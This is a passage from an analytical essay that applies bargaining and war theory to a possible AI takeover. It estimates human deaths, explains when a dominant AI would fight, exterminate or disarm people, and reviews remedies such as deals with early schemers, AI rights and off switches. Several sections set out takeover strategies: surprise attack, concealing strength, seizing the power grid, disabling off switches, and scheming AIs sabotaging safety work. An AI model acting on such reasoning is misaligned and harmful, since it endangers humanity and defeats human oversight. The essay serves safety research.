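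Soares thinks s could be far smaller than people's confidence suggests. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success and still think it may fail in nearly all possible worlds, because alignment may be too hard for a civilization like ours. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, as Soares imagines, s would be about 3 × 10⁻²³, and the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the losers even if they gave up everything they had.

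Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is so fixed. Over a few years, an illness, a scandal or a war over Taiwan could change who works on AI and how fast it advances. If all such events together made so little difference, Soares's own work on AI safety could make hardly any difference either. Soares agrees that the odds would be much better counting worlds that split off from ours fifty years ago. But humans in those worlds would have many more doomed civilizations to rescue, and less reason to see the people in ours as friends and family.

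The survivors might also decide not to keep the promise. Nobody today can bind people who will live after the danger has passed, and to them ten planets may seem a lot to give up for a world they will never see. Matolcsi compares the promise to a child's vow to spend one hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which a rich adult would probably honor. A critic answered that rich adults don't miss small sums because they run out of good uses for money, but a civilization that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives would miss every planet it gave up.

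Matolcsi lists several more ways the plan could fail. The AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different wishes, that it ignores them all. It might want something that decent people would refuse to give it, such as planets on which to do terrible things. It might also refuse to give up a real planet for simulators it had never seen. And if using nuclear weapons on the United States would help it take over, it would not hold back to avoid losing a few planets from its reward.

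The argument appeals to an AI's self-interest, so it is closer to bargaining than the argument that an AI might care slightly about humans. But humans in the world that needs saving have nothing to bargain with. Whether the AI accepts the offer depends on what it believes about other worlds and whether it cares what happens in them. An AI that wanted only to control the actual Earth would refuse.

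### How many people might die

Redwood Research combines these considerations to estimate that, if an AI took over, about half of all people would die on average, and there would be a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. These are informal guesses about a very speculative subject, but Redwood explains how it reached them.

It gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that humans are protected from industrial expansion. It then adjusts for a 30% chance that the motive is large (worth more than a thousandth of all resources) and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. Its final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

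Redwood adds about an 8% chance of mass death, and a 4% chance of extinction, from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. If expansion does not wipe out humanity, Redwood expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of all people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would have any such motive. The commenter who discussed aliens puts that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. If Redwood had started from 15% and kept its other assumptions, the chance that a small motive protects humans would fall from about 70% to 12%, and most people would probably die.

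Yudkowsky and Soares are even more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that survival is possible but that everyone dying is overwhelmingly more likely. They compare their book's title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison, which would still be right even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life. Christiano, whose estimate is close to Redwood's, gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people.

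Redwood Research thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. It expects a weaker AI to kill more people, because it would be harder for that AI to be sure of winning otherwise. If an AI would win with probability p without killing people, killing them can raise its chance of winning by at most 1 − p. At p = 0.999, that could still be worth up to a thousandth of everything the AI stands to gain, far too much for a slight concern for humans to outweigh. For an AI with only a one-in-a-billion chance of losing, it would be worth at most a billionth, so even a very slight concern could be enough to stop it, unless killing people also saved time or effort.

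## How a settlement can fail when conflict is cheap

The basic bargaining model assumes that the AI gives up nothing for peace except the share that humans keep. But an AI that left humans in place might have to watch them, protect its machines from them, and build its factories where they would not harm people. If the AI would lose little enough in a war, it might find these burdens worse than fighting, and then no division of resources would keep the peace.

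### When peace costs more than war

Let g be the cost of peace, which is what it costs the AI to leave humans in place, as a fraction of everything at stake. A settlement is then worth x − g to the AI instead of x, so it accepts only if

x ≥ p − a + g.

This lowers the largest human share from 1 − p + a to 1 − p + a − g. If g is larger than 1 − p + a, the AI would need more than the total available, so no settlement exists.

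The dominant AI in the earlier examples, with p = 0.999 and a = 0.0001, would concede at most 0.0011. If leaving humans in place reduced its payoff by 0.002, it would accept nothing below 1.0009, so it would do better by fighting even if humans handed over everything they owned. The same reduction would only lower the most that the strong AI, with p = 0.9 and a = 0.01, could concede from 0.11 to 0.108.

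Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that political scientists have neglected costly peace as a cause of war because their standard models assume that only fighting destroys value. Coe's rule is that costly peace is enough to cause war if and only if peace costs the two sides more in total than war does. Peace then leaves less to divide than war would, so no division can satisfy both sides.

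Coe's rule is too optimistic when one side is dominant. In the example, if a war would cost humans 0.1, its total cost is 0.1001, about fifty times the cost of peace, so the rule implies that a deal should exist. No deal exists, because almost all of the saving from avoiding war goes to humans, who cannot transfer it to the AI.

War saves the AI g only if it ends the burden. Coe counts any cost of peace that continues after a war as a cost of the war. An AI that won and then kept guarding the survivors would save very little, so this motive for war is a motive to kill people or make them permanently harmless.

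### What the cost of peace might contain

The largest item would probably be protection against rival AIs. Humans who could not defeat an AI themselves might build another one that could. Suppose they have one chance in 10,000 each year of building a rival that would take half of everything from then on. If the dominant AI values each year 1% less than the one before, its expected loss is about 0.5% of everything, more than four times what it would concede. If it values each year only 0.1% less, the expected loss is about 4.5%. The AI could reduce this risk by spending resources on guards, and g would be the lowest total it could achieve for that spending plus the expected loss from the remaining risk.

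A patient AI has more reason to fight, because a war uses up output once, while guarding humans uses it up every year. Suppose a war would take 1% of one year's output, and guards would take 0.2% of output every year. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the war takes one ten-thousandth of the present value of all the AI's future output and the guards take two thousandths, which are the values of a and g in the example above. At 0.1% a year, the war's share falls to one hundred-thousandth, and the guards' share stays the same.

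Powell analyzes this choice between two states that must spend part of their income on arms to deter each other. If both are very patient, at least one prefers to attack when war would destroy a smaller fraction of their resources than they spend on keeping the peace. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, while the Soviet Union was building up its nuclear forces. Eisenhower thought that the United States could deter an attack, but that the expense of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting the war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, so a heavy burden of deterrence doesn't make war inevitable, even when a president thinks this way.

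Coe's main case is closer to that of a dominant AI, because one side was far stronger. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States tried to contain Iraq with economic sanctions, nearby troops, no-fly zones, weapons inspections and occasional air strikes. These measures reduced the chance that Iraq would acquire nuclear weapons and made a future war easier for the United States to win. But they cost money every year and had no natural end. Coe argues that the United States invaded in 2003 because containment had come to look more expensive than war.

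That explanation is open to dispute, because Lake, as described earlier, attributes the same war largely to self-delusion in both governments. The two accounts can be combined, since a government that underestimates the cost of a war will find containment expensive by comparison. An AI could likewise underestimate the cost of fighting humans, and g has to exceed only what the AI believes it would lose.

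The cost of peace could include other losses. Keeping Earth habitable might force the AI to limit pollution and waste heat, but g should not include this loss if m, the share humans need to live, already does. Coe also includes the production people give up when they expect someone else to take the proceeds, and uses this to explain the American War of Independence. An AI that taxed humans and still needed their work would bear some of that loss.

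The arguments that a slight concern for humans would save them also need to allow for g. An AI that has already won, and that would give up a share k of all resources to keep humans alive, will spare them if

k ≥ m + g.

Even if humans needed only a billionth of all resources, an AI willing to devote two billionths to them would refuse a settlement if guarding them took another ten billionths.

### Disarming humans instead of killing them

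A dominant AI might have an alternative to expensive guards and extermination. It could seize the advanced chips and data centers, watch the factories that make new ones, and leave people their homes and farms. The superiority that would let it win a war with little loss should let it do this with little loss too. Coe similarly argues that states often have measures short of war that are effective and inexpensive enough to prevent one. In the earlier example, if disarming humans reduced g from 0.002 to 0.0005, they could again hold up to 0.0006 of everything.

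The threat of force might even be enough to deter attempts to build a rival to the AI. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro about states that try to build nuclear weapons. Building them takes years, so a stronger state that can see the program has time to strike before the weapons are ready. The weaker state knows this and has no reason to start. If an AI could see every attempt to build a rival, it would only need to keep watching.

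How well this works depends on how much humans could hide. A large new data center is hard to conceal, but someone can copy a trained AI model onto a few drives and hide them in a cupboard. If a rival AI could start small, the guards would have to search many more places, and people would have to accept surveillance far more intrusive than arms inspections.

Disarmament could also make humans easier to kill, because some of the machines they could use to build a rival could also help them resist. Suppose that losing these machines raised the AI's chance of winning from 0.999 to 0.9999 and cut its cost of conflict from 0.0001 to 0.00001. The AI would then concede at most 0.00011, and a g of 0.0005 would again be too high. Disarmament therefore saves humans only if it reduces the cost of guarding them enough to offset their greater weakness.

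When the AI is certain to win (p = 1), a settlement exists only if g is no larger than a, meaning that watching disarmed humans forever is no worse for the AI than getting rid of them once. This could well be true if killing people were slow or risky, or if the watching took only a few sensors that the AI would have built anyway. But it has to be true of whatever AI humans face, and being much stronger than humans makes both g and a smaller.

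In Coe's account, peace is costly partly because the sides cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. If humans could make an unbreakable promise never to build a rival AI, the AI would need no guards and g would be close to zero. Anything that made such a promise easier to check would help humans in the same way.

Coe also concludes that if peace costs more than war, a war can leave both sides better off on average, so outsiders who prevent it by making war more costly may do harm. This conclusion has little relevance to humans facing extermination, who would prefer almost any peace they could survive. They would still benefit from raising the AI's cost of conflict, because the AI would then tolerate a more costly peace.

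### When the AI does not know what humans will accept

Deals can also fail if peace costs the AI nothing. Suppose g = 0 and the AI knows only that h, the humans' cost of conflict, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and C. The AI demands a share x, and humans either accept or fight.

Humans fight if x is larger than p + h, that is, if h is smaller than x − p. The probability of this is (x − p)/C.

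If the AI raises its demand by a tiny amount, it gains that amount whenever humans accept. But it also makes refusal slightly more likely, and each refusal costs it x − (p − a), the difference between getting its demand and fighting. At the best demand, the gain and the loss are equal:

1 − (x − p)/C = (x − p + a)/C.

Solving for x gives

x = p + (C − a)/2,

up to a maximum of 1. If a is C or more, the AI demands only p and takes no risk. Otherwise, as long as the maximum doesn't apply, the probability of war is

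(C − a)/(2C).

This is a simple case of the rule from Fearon's appendix described earlier.

In an even contest, with p = 0.5 and C = 0.4, the AI demands 0.65 if conflict would cost it 0.1, and the probability of war is 37.5%. If conflict would cost it nothing, it demands 0.7, and the probability rises to 50%. The AI demands more when conflict costs it less because a refusal would do it less harm.

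Partial information also does less to prevent war when the AI's cost of conflict, a, is low. With a = 0.1, narrowing the range of possible human costs from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the probability of war from 37.5% to 25%. With a = 0, the same improvement leaves it at 50%, because the AI uses the better information to make a demand that is just as risky as before.

Humans could not solve this problem by telling the AI what a war would cost them. If the AI demanded less from humans who said that a war would cost them little, all humans would say so, and the AI would learn nothing. Fearon proves that in this game such statements leave the probability of war unchanged, as long as the AI doesn't choose its demands at random. The same difficulty arose before the First World War, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany in July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders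 discounted the warning because they expected Russia to bluff, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Actions can be more convincing than statements if they are hard to fake. For example, shelters and food reserves reduce the harm a war would do to humans, and an AI could see them. But Fearon notes that states often show resolve by taking steps that create a real risk of war, such as mobilizing troops, so signaling may not make peace more likely overall.

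### Peace by submission

The same calculation gives a very different result when the AI is much stronger. The table shows what happens when C = 0.4 and conflict costs the AI nothing.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | Share the AI demands | Share left to humans if they accept | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
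| 0.99 | 100% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 0.25% |

When p is 0.8 or higher, the AI demands everything. Humans then fight only if h is less than 1 − p, so the probability of war is (1 − p)/C, which falls toward zero as the AI gets stronger. At p = 0.99, there is only a 1 in 40 chance that war would cost humans little enough for them to fight rather than give up everything.

War is thus unlikely with a dominant AI because humans would almost always surrender. The last column alone could make humans look safest against the strongest AI, which leaves them nothing.

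Even this kind of peace depends on m, the share humans need to live. At p = 0.99, if m is 0.1%, the AI's best demand is 99.9%, and the probability of war is 2.25%. If m is 2%, war is certain, because the AI expects to get 99% by fighting and would not settle for 98%.

People might also fight a losing war to earn a reputation for being hard to rule. Fearon's examples are the Finns and the Chechens, who fought much stronger opponents. Such a reputation deters future attackers by making them expect heavy losses. It would do very little to deter an AI that lost nothing by fighting and expected no other opponents to copy the humans' example.

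### An AI whose strength is secret

So far, humans have known how strong the AI is. If they didn't, they might refuse terms that they would otherwise accept. Let r be the humans' own estimate of their chance of winning. They will let the AI have at most 1 − r + h, and the AI wants at least p − a, so a deal requires

r ≤ 1 − p + a + h.

For the dominant AI, with h = 0.1, the limit is about 10%. If humans thought they had a 15% chance of winning, they would concede at most 95% of everything, and the AI would insist on at least 99.89%. The two sides would then go to war, even though humans' actual chance of winning was 0.1%.

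Fearon argues that rational sides should not disagree for long about their chances in a war unless each has information the other lacks. Both know this and would gain by sharing what they know, but sharing can destroy the advantage that the information gives them. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew its own army's quality. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan's government would have accepted a compromise. But it couldn't have convinced the Russians of its strength by talking, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

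An AI might face the same difficulty. If its strength came from security flaws it had found in human computer systems, demonstrating them would let people fix them. It would also gain little by proving its strength. In the example, peace is worth at most 0.0011 more than war to the dominant AI, so it would not reveal anything that lowered its chance of winning by much more than that. Since it would lose little by fighting, it could go to war without first showing humans how strong it is.

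### Striking first

The possibility of a surprise attack can make a deal unstable even if both sides are fully informed. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise, and the usual remedy of punishing a betrayal later fails because the victim would be dead.

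Let p₁ be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks first, and p₂ its chance if humans do. The AI will keep the peace if its share is more than p₁ − a, and humans will keep it if the AI's share is less than p₂ + h. No stable deal exists if

p₁ − p₂ > a + h.

Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.999 if it struck first, but only 0.8 if humans first cut the power to its data centers. If war would cost the AI a = 0.0001 and humans h = 0.1, the AI would attack unless it had more than 99.89% of everything, and humans would attack unless it had less than 90%, so no division would prevent war. If war would cost humans 0.5 instead, they would not attack even if the AI had everything, and a deal that gave the AI more than 99.89% would prevent war.

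A fully dominant AI would win no matter who attacked first, so the gap between p₁ and p₂ would be small. The danger is greater while humans still have a good first strike and know they may soon lose it. Fearon doubts that, even among states, first-strike advantages often rule out every stable deal. Leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

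### Taking without asking

Even if a bargaining range exists, the AI might never propose a deal, because an offer would warn humans. That warning may benefit them more than the offer benefits the AI.

Suppose the dominant AI would win a surprise attack with probability 0.999, but would win with probability 0.95 if humans had time to prepare. Attacking without warning is worth 0.9989 to it. Demanding everything is worth 1 if humans accept and 0.9499 if they refuse. The AI should therefore make the demand only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below about 2.2%. If it believes that a war would cost humans between 0 and 0.4, as before, the chance of refusal is 12.5%, so it attacks without making a demand, even though humans might have been willing to surrender.

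An AI so strong that a warning made no difference would have less reason to attack by surprise. If humans refused its demand, it could fight the same war anyway, and if they accepted, it would avoid the cost a of fighting. It might still not ask if negotiations would delay it more than a war would.

The AI could also take things without starting a war, by presenting humans with a fait accompli. States have often taken small territories this way. An AI might transfer money to itself, occupy unused land or take over computing power, and leave humans to decide whether to respond.

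Seizing something can also change the AI's odds of winning a war. If the odds were even and a war would cost humans the equivalent of 10% of everything at stake, they would let the AI have up to 60%. If the AI first took over the power grid, and this raised its chance of winning to 70%, they would let it have up to 80%. A model in which the chance of winning stays fixed leaves out this advantage, which the AI would lose if it asked for the power grid and waited for an answer.

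The possibility of seizure also weakens the protection that humans get from the AI's cost of conflict, *a*, because the AI incurs that cost only if there is a fight. If humans expected to lose more by fighting than they could win, they would let the AI take everything except what they needed to live, and it would avoid even the small cost that was supposed to restrain it.

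## Whether a deal made earlier would hold once the AI is dominant

Humans will have the most bargaining power before an AI becomes dominant, while they can still switch it off, refuse to build its successor or win a conflict. They could try to agree on good terms then, but once dominant, the AI could break the deal and lose almost nothing. If humans expect this, they may prefer to start a preventive war while they still have a chance of winning.

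### Why the AI's promise would not be credible

Suppose the disputed resources yield a prize of 1 in each of ten periods, or 10 in total. Humans have a 40% chance of winning a conflict in the first period, but only a 0.1% chance from the second period on, once the AI is dominant. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, and humans lose a one-time 0.1 by fighting. Fighting in the first period is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9 to them.

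Waiting is worth much less, at most about 1.01. In the first period the AI can concede at most the whole prize, which is 1. In the other nine periods combined, it would concede no more than about 0.01, because by then it could take the rest by force.

Both sides would gain from a deal that gave humans 3.95 over the ten periods. The AI would keep 6.05, slightly more than the 6 it could expect from fighting at once. But even if the AI gave humans the whole first prize, it would still owe them 2.95 when it became dominant, and it would then have no reason to hand that over. Humans can foresee this, so they fight rather than accept the deal.

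Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war. Let B be everything the two sides have to divide, A₁ and A₂ what fighting is worth to the AI in the first and second periods, and H₁ what fighting is worth to humans in the first. If both sides value all periods equally, war follows when

A₂ − A₁ > B − (A₁ + H₁).

The left side measures how much the AI's power grows in one period. The right side is the surplus that humans and the AI save by not fighting. In the example, the AI's power grows by about 2.99 and the surplus is only about 0.1. A₁ cancels, so the condition reduces to A₂ + H₁ > B. Humans can get 3.9 by fighting now and the AI can get 8.99 by fighting later, which adds up to 12.89, more than the 10 there is to divide.

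The table shows what happens if humans start from different positions and their chance of winning always falls to 0.1% in the second period. It assumes that the AI loses a ten-thousandth of everything still at stake by fighting.

| Human chance of winning now | Value to humans of fighting now | Most the AI would concede over ten periods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.9 | 1.01 | War |
| 40% | 3.9 | 1.01 | War |
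| 20% | 1.9 | 1.01 | War |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.00 | Peace |
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.50 | Peace |
| 0.1% | −0.09 | 0.01 | Peace |

Humans fight if their chance of winning is above about 11%. Once the AI is dominant, they have no reason to fight, because war would leave them worse off than getting nothing. War is therefore a risk while the AI is becoming dominant, after which the risk is that humans get almost nothing from peace.

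### Slower shifts and small concessions

A gradual shift in power is less dangerous than a sudden one. Suppose there is an equal prize in each of ten periods, and the human chance of winning a fight falls in equal steps from 40% in the first period to 0.1% in the tenth. The AI could let humans have about 80% of the first prize, 71% of the second and so on down to 0.1% of the last. Humans would get the equivalent of 4 prizes in total, slightly more than by fighting at the start, and neither side would ever gain by attacking. The AI would be compensating humans early for the power they later lose. But this would not keep anyone alive at the end, since the AI could also seize whatever humans had saved.

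How large a shift the two sides can survive depends on the cost of war. Powell considers two very patient sides with a prize that lasts forever. A one-time shift leads to war if the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than

d/(1 − d),

where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the prize, the limit is 25 percentage points. If war destroys only 1%, the limit is about one point. Cheap conflict therefore makes even small shifts in power dangerous, as long as humans still have something to gain by fighting.

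A deal itself can also shift power, because an AI could use the resources it receives to become stronger. Powell works through a model by Fearon in which two sides bargain over territory that helps its owner win wars. They never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. Instead, one side keeps making demands that leave the other indifferent between giving in and fighting.

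Suppose an AI and humans divide the world's computing power in this way, and the AI's chance of winning equals its share. Powell's equation then implies that its share grows each round by

c(1 − δ)²,

where c is the humans' one-time cost of war and δ is the value both sides now place on one unit of the prize a round later. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the AI gains one percentage point per round. If it started with 10%, it would have everything after 90 rounds, and humans would never have had a good moment to fight.

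### How fast an AI's power might grow

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. First, AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, and developers have a financial incentive to keep doing so. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, so an AI's military strength might also jump. Third, AIs that help improve AI could speed up their own progress. Goldstein adds that an AI might anticipate a preventive attack and strike first.

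Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Some scholars also think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from growing stronger.

Goldstein's evidence about AI dates from 2024 or earlier, but later developments support the argument. In 2026, Salib and Goldstein cited OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both released the previous winter, as signs that progress was, if anything, accelerating.

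Faster progress in AI does not translate directly into better odds for the AI in a war. An AI could improve greatly at software and still depend on humans for electricity, or it could find one weakness that changed the odds overnight. Humans might therefore not know which row of the table described their situation. They could start a war against an AI that would never have become dominant, or wait until fighting was hopeless.

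The same commitment problem may also explain coups and civil wars, since Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found it in models of them. In one model, a poor majority governs a country and a rich elite can stage a coup only during an economic crisis. The majority would like to prevent the coup by promising years of low taxes, but it will have no reason to keep them low once the crisis ends. In another, rebels fight a temporarily weak government because it could take back any concessions once it recovered.

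Powell also discusses work by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo on parties that expect to lose power. Such a party may protect its policies with legal procedures that stop its opponents from undoing them, even if this makes the policies less effective. De Figueiredo found support for this in when American states adopted certain procedural laws. Humans might likewise try to lock in protections while they are still in charge. But courts make a party's opponents follow those procedures, and no court could force a dominant AI to do so.

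A lasting deal would have to make sure that the AI lost something by breaking it, or that the AI never became dominant.

### Bargaining over power itself

The most direct remedy is for the AI to stay weak enough that it still has reason to keep its promise. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength to reassure a declining one. In his basic model, war never occurs if the two sides can bargain over military capabilities as well as territory, however large the expected shift in power.

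In the ten-period example, humans would prefer peace if their chance of winning stayed at about 32% or more after the first period. The AI would also prefer such a peace to fighting at once, because it would avoid a 40% chance of losing everything, even though it would give up the chance to become dominant.

Goldstein also recommends limits on AI growth, but sees no obvious compromise over whether an AI may improve itself, because even limited improvement shifts power. The example suggests this is too pessimistic. Humans could accept a fall from 40% to 32% in the first period, so they could allow some improvement as long as they stopped the AI from going much further.

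States have made deals of this kind. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux also suggests that preemptive wars are rare partly because states negotiate before a situation becomes that dangerous, but this is hard to test because states may also avoid war for other reasons.

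Limits on AI would be harder to check than limits on battleships. Chadefaux acknowledges that a state cannot easily give up knowledge or experience, but argues that these matter mainly in combination with material assets. This suggests that humans could control an AI's power by limiting its chips, though the limit would have to tighten if the AI learned to use those chips more efficiently.

Chadefaux identifies other ways such negotiations can fail. Some capabilities come all at once, as when a state acquires its first nuclear weapon. A rising side that cares less about the future than its rival does may refuse to give up enough today. Third parties and domestic politics can also prevent a deal. For example, a government might refuse to restrain its own AI if it feared that restraint would help another country.

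The limits would solve the commitment problem if humans could enforce them, because an AI that broke the deal would risk losing a war. But they would work by preventing the AI from becoming dominant, so they would not help against an AI that is already dominant.

### Paying early AIs for help

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AIs that secretly have harmful goals but are too weak to take over. Such an AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. In return, the developers would give money to a foundation, which would use it to further the AI's interests as long as this did no harm. Most of the money would stay invested until humans could better check whether the AI had kept its side.

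The proposal avoids the commitment problem by choosing a partner that does not expect to become dominant. Redwood Research has in mind AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. These AIs can also expect more capable models to replace them. Suppose such an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 1% chance of getting everything by betraying humans. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that humans will stay in control and keep the deal, any offer above 2% of everything is better than betrayal.

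As long as humans remain in control, the early AI loses its payment if investigators later find that it cheated. If a later AI takes over, nobody will be left to pay the early AI, so the early AI has a stake in preventing a takeover. But the later AI never agreed to the deal and has nothing to lose under it.

The early AI might instead help its successor take over. Redwood Research compares this to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope of a reward from the attackers. It thinks humans can usually make the better offer, because they already exist and can negotiate openly, while the successor may have different goals. But if the two AIs wanted the same thing, the early one might prefer to help the later one.

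The early AI might also not believe the offer. It has no legal standing to sue if the developer breaks the deal, and it could suspect the deal is another test because researchers sometimes train or test AIs with false information. Revealing its true goals could lead developers to retrain it, and it might not remember the negotiation afterward. To make offers more credible, Redwood Research suggests independent trustees, a record of kept promises and clear rules about when developers may lie to AIs.

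Timing is another difficulty, because the AI has to be capable enough to help but too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Redwood Research thinks a misaligned AI's prospects would improve drastically once it could fully automate AI research. If progress were fast, developers might have very little time to make a deal.

### Legal rights

Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans and AIs could make a credible contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, the other would not survive to sue. The property and contract rights they propose would instead support many trades, each small enough for courts to enforce.

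They also want to attach duties to these rights. For example, the law could forbid AIs to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose, so fines and bans could deter it.

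But these penalties work only while humans can enforce them. Once the AI is dominant, it can ignore a fine and keep its property by force. It would then lose only the remaining value of trade with humans. Salib and Goldstein think this trade could stay valuable for a long time if AIs were short of chips, which people do not need to survive, but not if AIs were short of energy. They accept that "we are dead either way", with or without AI rights, if the first AI that humans consider for rights is already extremely powerful.

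The greater concern is that rights could help an AI become dominant. It could earn money peacefully, use it to gain more power, and attack once it no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI of moderate power without rights would attack immediately, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They acknowledge that the later conflict could be much worse for humans. In the ten-period example, waiting lowers humans' expected payoff from 3.9 to about 1.01. The delay therefore helps humans only if they use it to limit the AI's power or improve their own position.

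Salib and Goldstein favor granting AIs rights early, before they are dangerous. Humans could then exploit AIs without giving them anything, so by choosing to trade instead, humans would give up an advantage to show good intentions. This choice might convince later AIs that humans preferred cooperation.

One objection is that humans might find it hard to withdraw these rights. Salib and Goldstein doubt this, because people would probably unite against AIs that had done something frightening. But the easier it is for humans to withdraw the rights, the less reason AIs have to rely on those rights. If the frightening event were a successful takeover, humans could no longer withdraw them.

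### Threatening what the AI wants

Humans could try to keep some way of hurting the AI after it became dominant. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing those chips could hurt an AI badly but might hurt people much less, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

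If such a system works with probability w and destroys a fraction f of what the AI wants, it adds about wf to a, the AI's cost of conflict. A system that worked half the time and destroyed a tenth of what the AI wants would raise the dominant AI's largest concession from 0.11% to about 5.1%. To make the early promise in the ten-period example credible, wf would have to be about 0.32.

Destroying chip production might do much less damage than that. If it delayed the AI by only five years, an AI that valued each year 1% less than the one before would lose about 5% of the prize's value, or about 0.5% if it valued each year 0.1% less. The threat would also weaken if the AI built factories that humans could not reach.

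The AI would have strong reason to disable the system before breaking the deal. Goldstein points out that a dispute over an off switch is a dispute over power, since an AI that accepts one becomes weaker. If the AI saw humans building such a system, it might attack before they finished. An automatic system would make the threat more credible than one that relied on frightened people, but it could go off by mistake. That risk would make peace less attractive to the AI, and if it were large enough, the AI might prefer to fight.

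### AI enforcement

Another proposal is to let AIs enforce the deal. Citizens can usually trust contracts because the state punishes people who break them, but countries have no government above them to do so. AIs might be able to punish violations if they controlled powerful weapons and reliably followed agreed rules. They might also be able to inspect one another, or train a new AI together to uphold an agreement. This could help rival countries avoid a war over AI, since each might prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to the risk of losing everything.

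It is hard to see how outside enforcers would protect humans from an AI that was already dominant. The AI could ignore any enforcers weaker than itself, and if some were strong enough to punish it, it would not be dominant. A group of AIs could enforce the deal on one another while they were evenly matched, but they could also agree to divide what humans owned.

The AI could instead change its own goals so that it would never want to break the deal. Its cost of conflict would then stay high even if humans could do nothing to it. But humans would have to verify the change before the AI became dominant, and they might not be able to predict its later behavior by inspecting its internal workings. Even a new AI that both sides trained together could contain hidden sabotage.

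This would be easier than aligning the AI completely, since humans would only need to check that it would keep one promise. But the AI would have to keep that promise through every later change it made to itself, and so would every successor it built. A mistake in the terms could also be permanent. If the AI promised to obey the law, for instance, whoever controlled the law could still take everything from everyone else.

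## How people, states and language models behave when the other side can barely resist

In the bargaining model, a dominant AI takes nearly everything and humans don't resist. This assumes that the strong side cares only about its own share, and that the weak side gives in whenever it would gain nothing by resisting. Nobody can test either assumption on a dominant AI, but there is indirect evidence. Experimenters have given people almost complete power over someone else's money, powerful states have often threatened weak ones, and language models have played some of the same games as people.

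### When a refusal does less damage

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a recipient part of a sum of money. If the recipient accepts, each keeps their part. If the recipient refuses, neither gets anything. The game resembles Fearon's simplest version of bargaining, with refusal in place of war. Real proposers often offer half. If both players cared only about money, the recipient would accept any amount, so the proposer would offer almost nothing.

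Proposers in the ultimatum game might offer more than the minimum because they want to be fair or because they fear a refusal. Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, tried to separate the two motives with a version in which a refusal multiplies both shares by a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0, this is the ordinary game. If it is 0.9, each player loses only a tenth of their share when the recipient refuses. Game theory predicts the same tiny offer in both cases, because the recipient still loses by refusing. In the experiment, offers fell as refusals became less damaging.

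*Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining* (Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf, 2004) examines which people lower their offers. Van Dijk and colleagues asked 183 students at Leiden University to divide 100 chips, worth about $4 in total. Each student believed that another student would receive the offer, but in fact all of them were proposers. Before the bargaining, the students had chosen between ways of splitting points with a stranger who could not respond. Those who mostly chose equal splits were classed as prosocial, and those who mostly tried to get the most for themselves, or to beat the other person, were classed as proself.

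The table shows the average number of chips that each group offered.

| Type of student | Refusal destroys everything | Refusal destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 48 | 45 |
| Proself | 46 | 32 |

The small drop among prosocial students could be due to chance. The two groups made almost identical offers when a refusal would destroy everything, so nobody could have predicted from those offers how differently the groups would behave once the threat was nearly gone. Similarly, an AI that treated humans well while they could switch it off might belong to either group.

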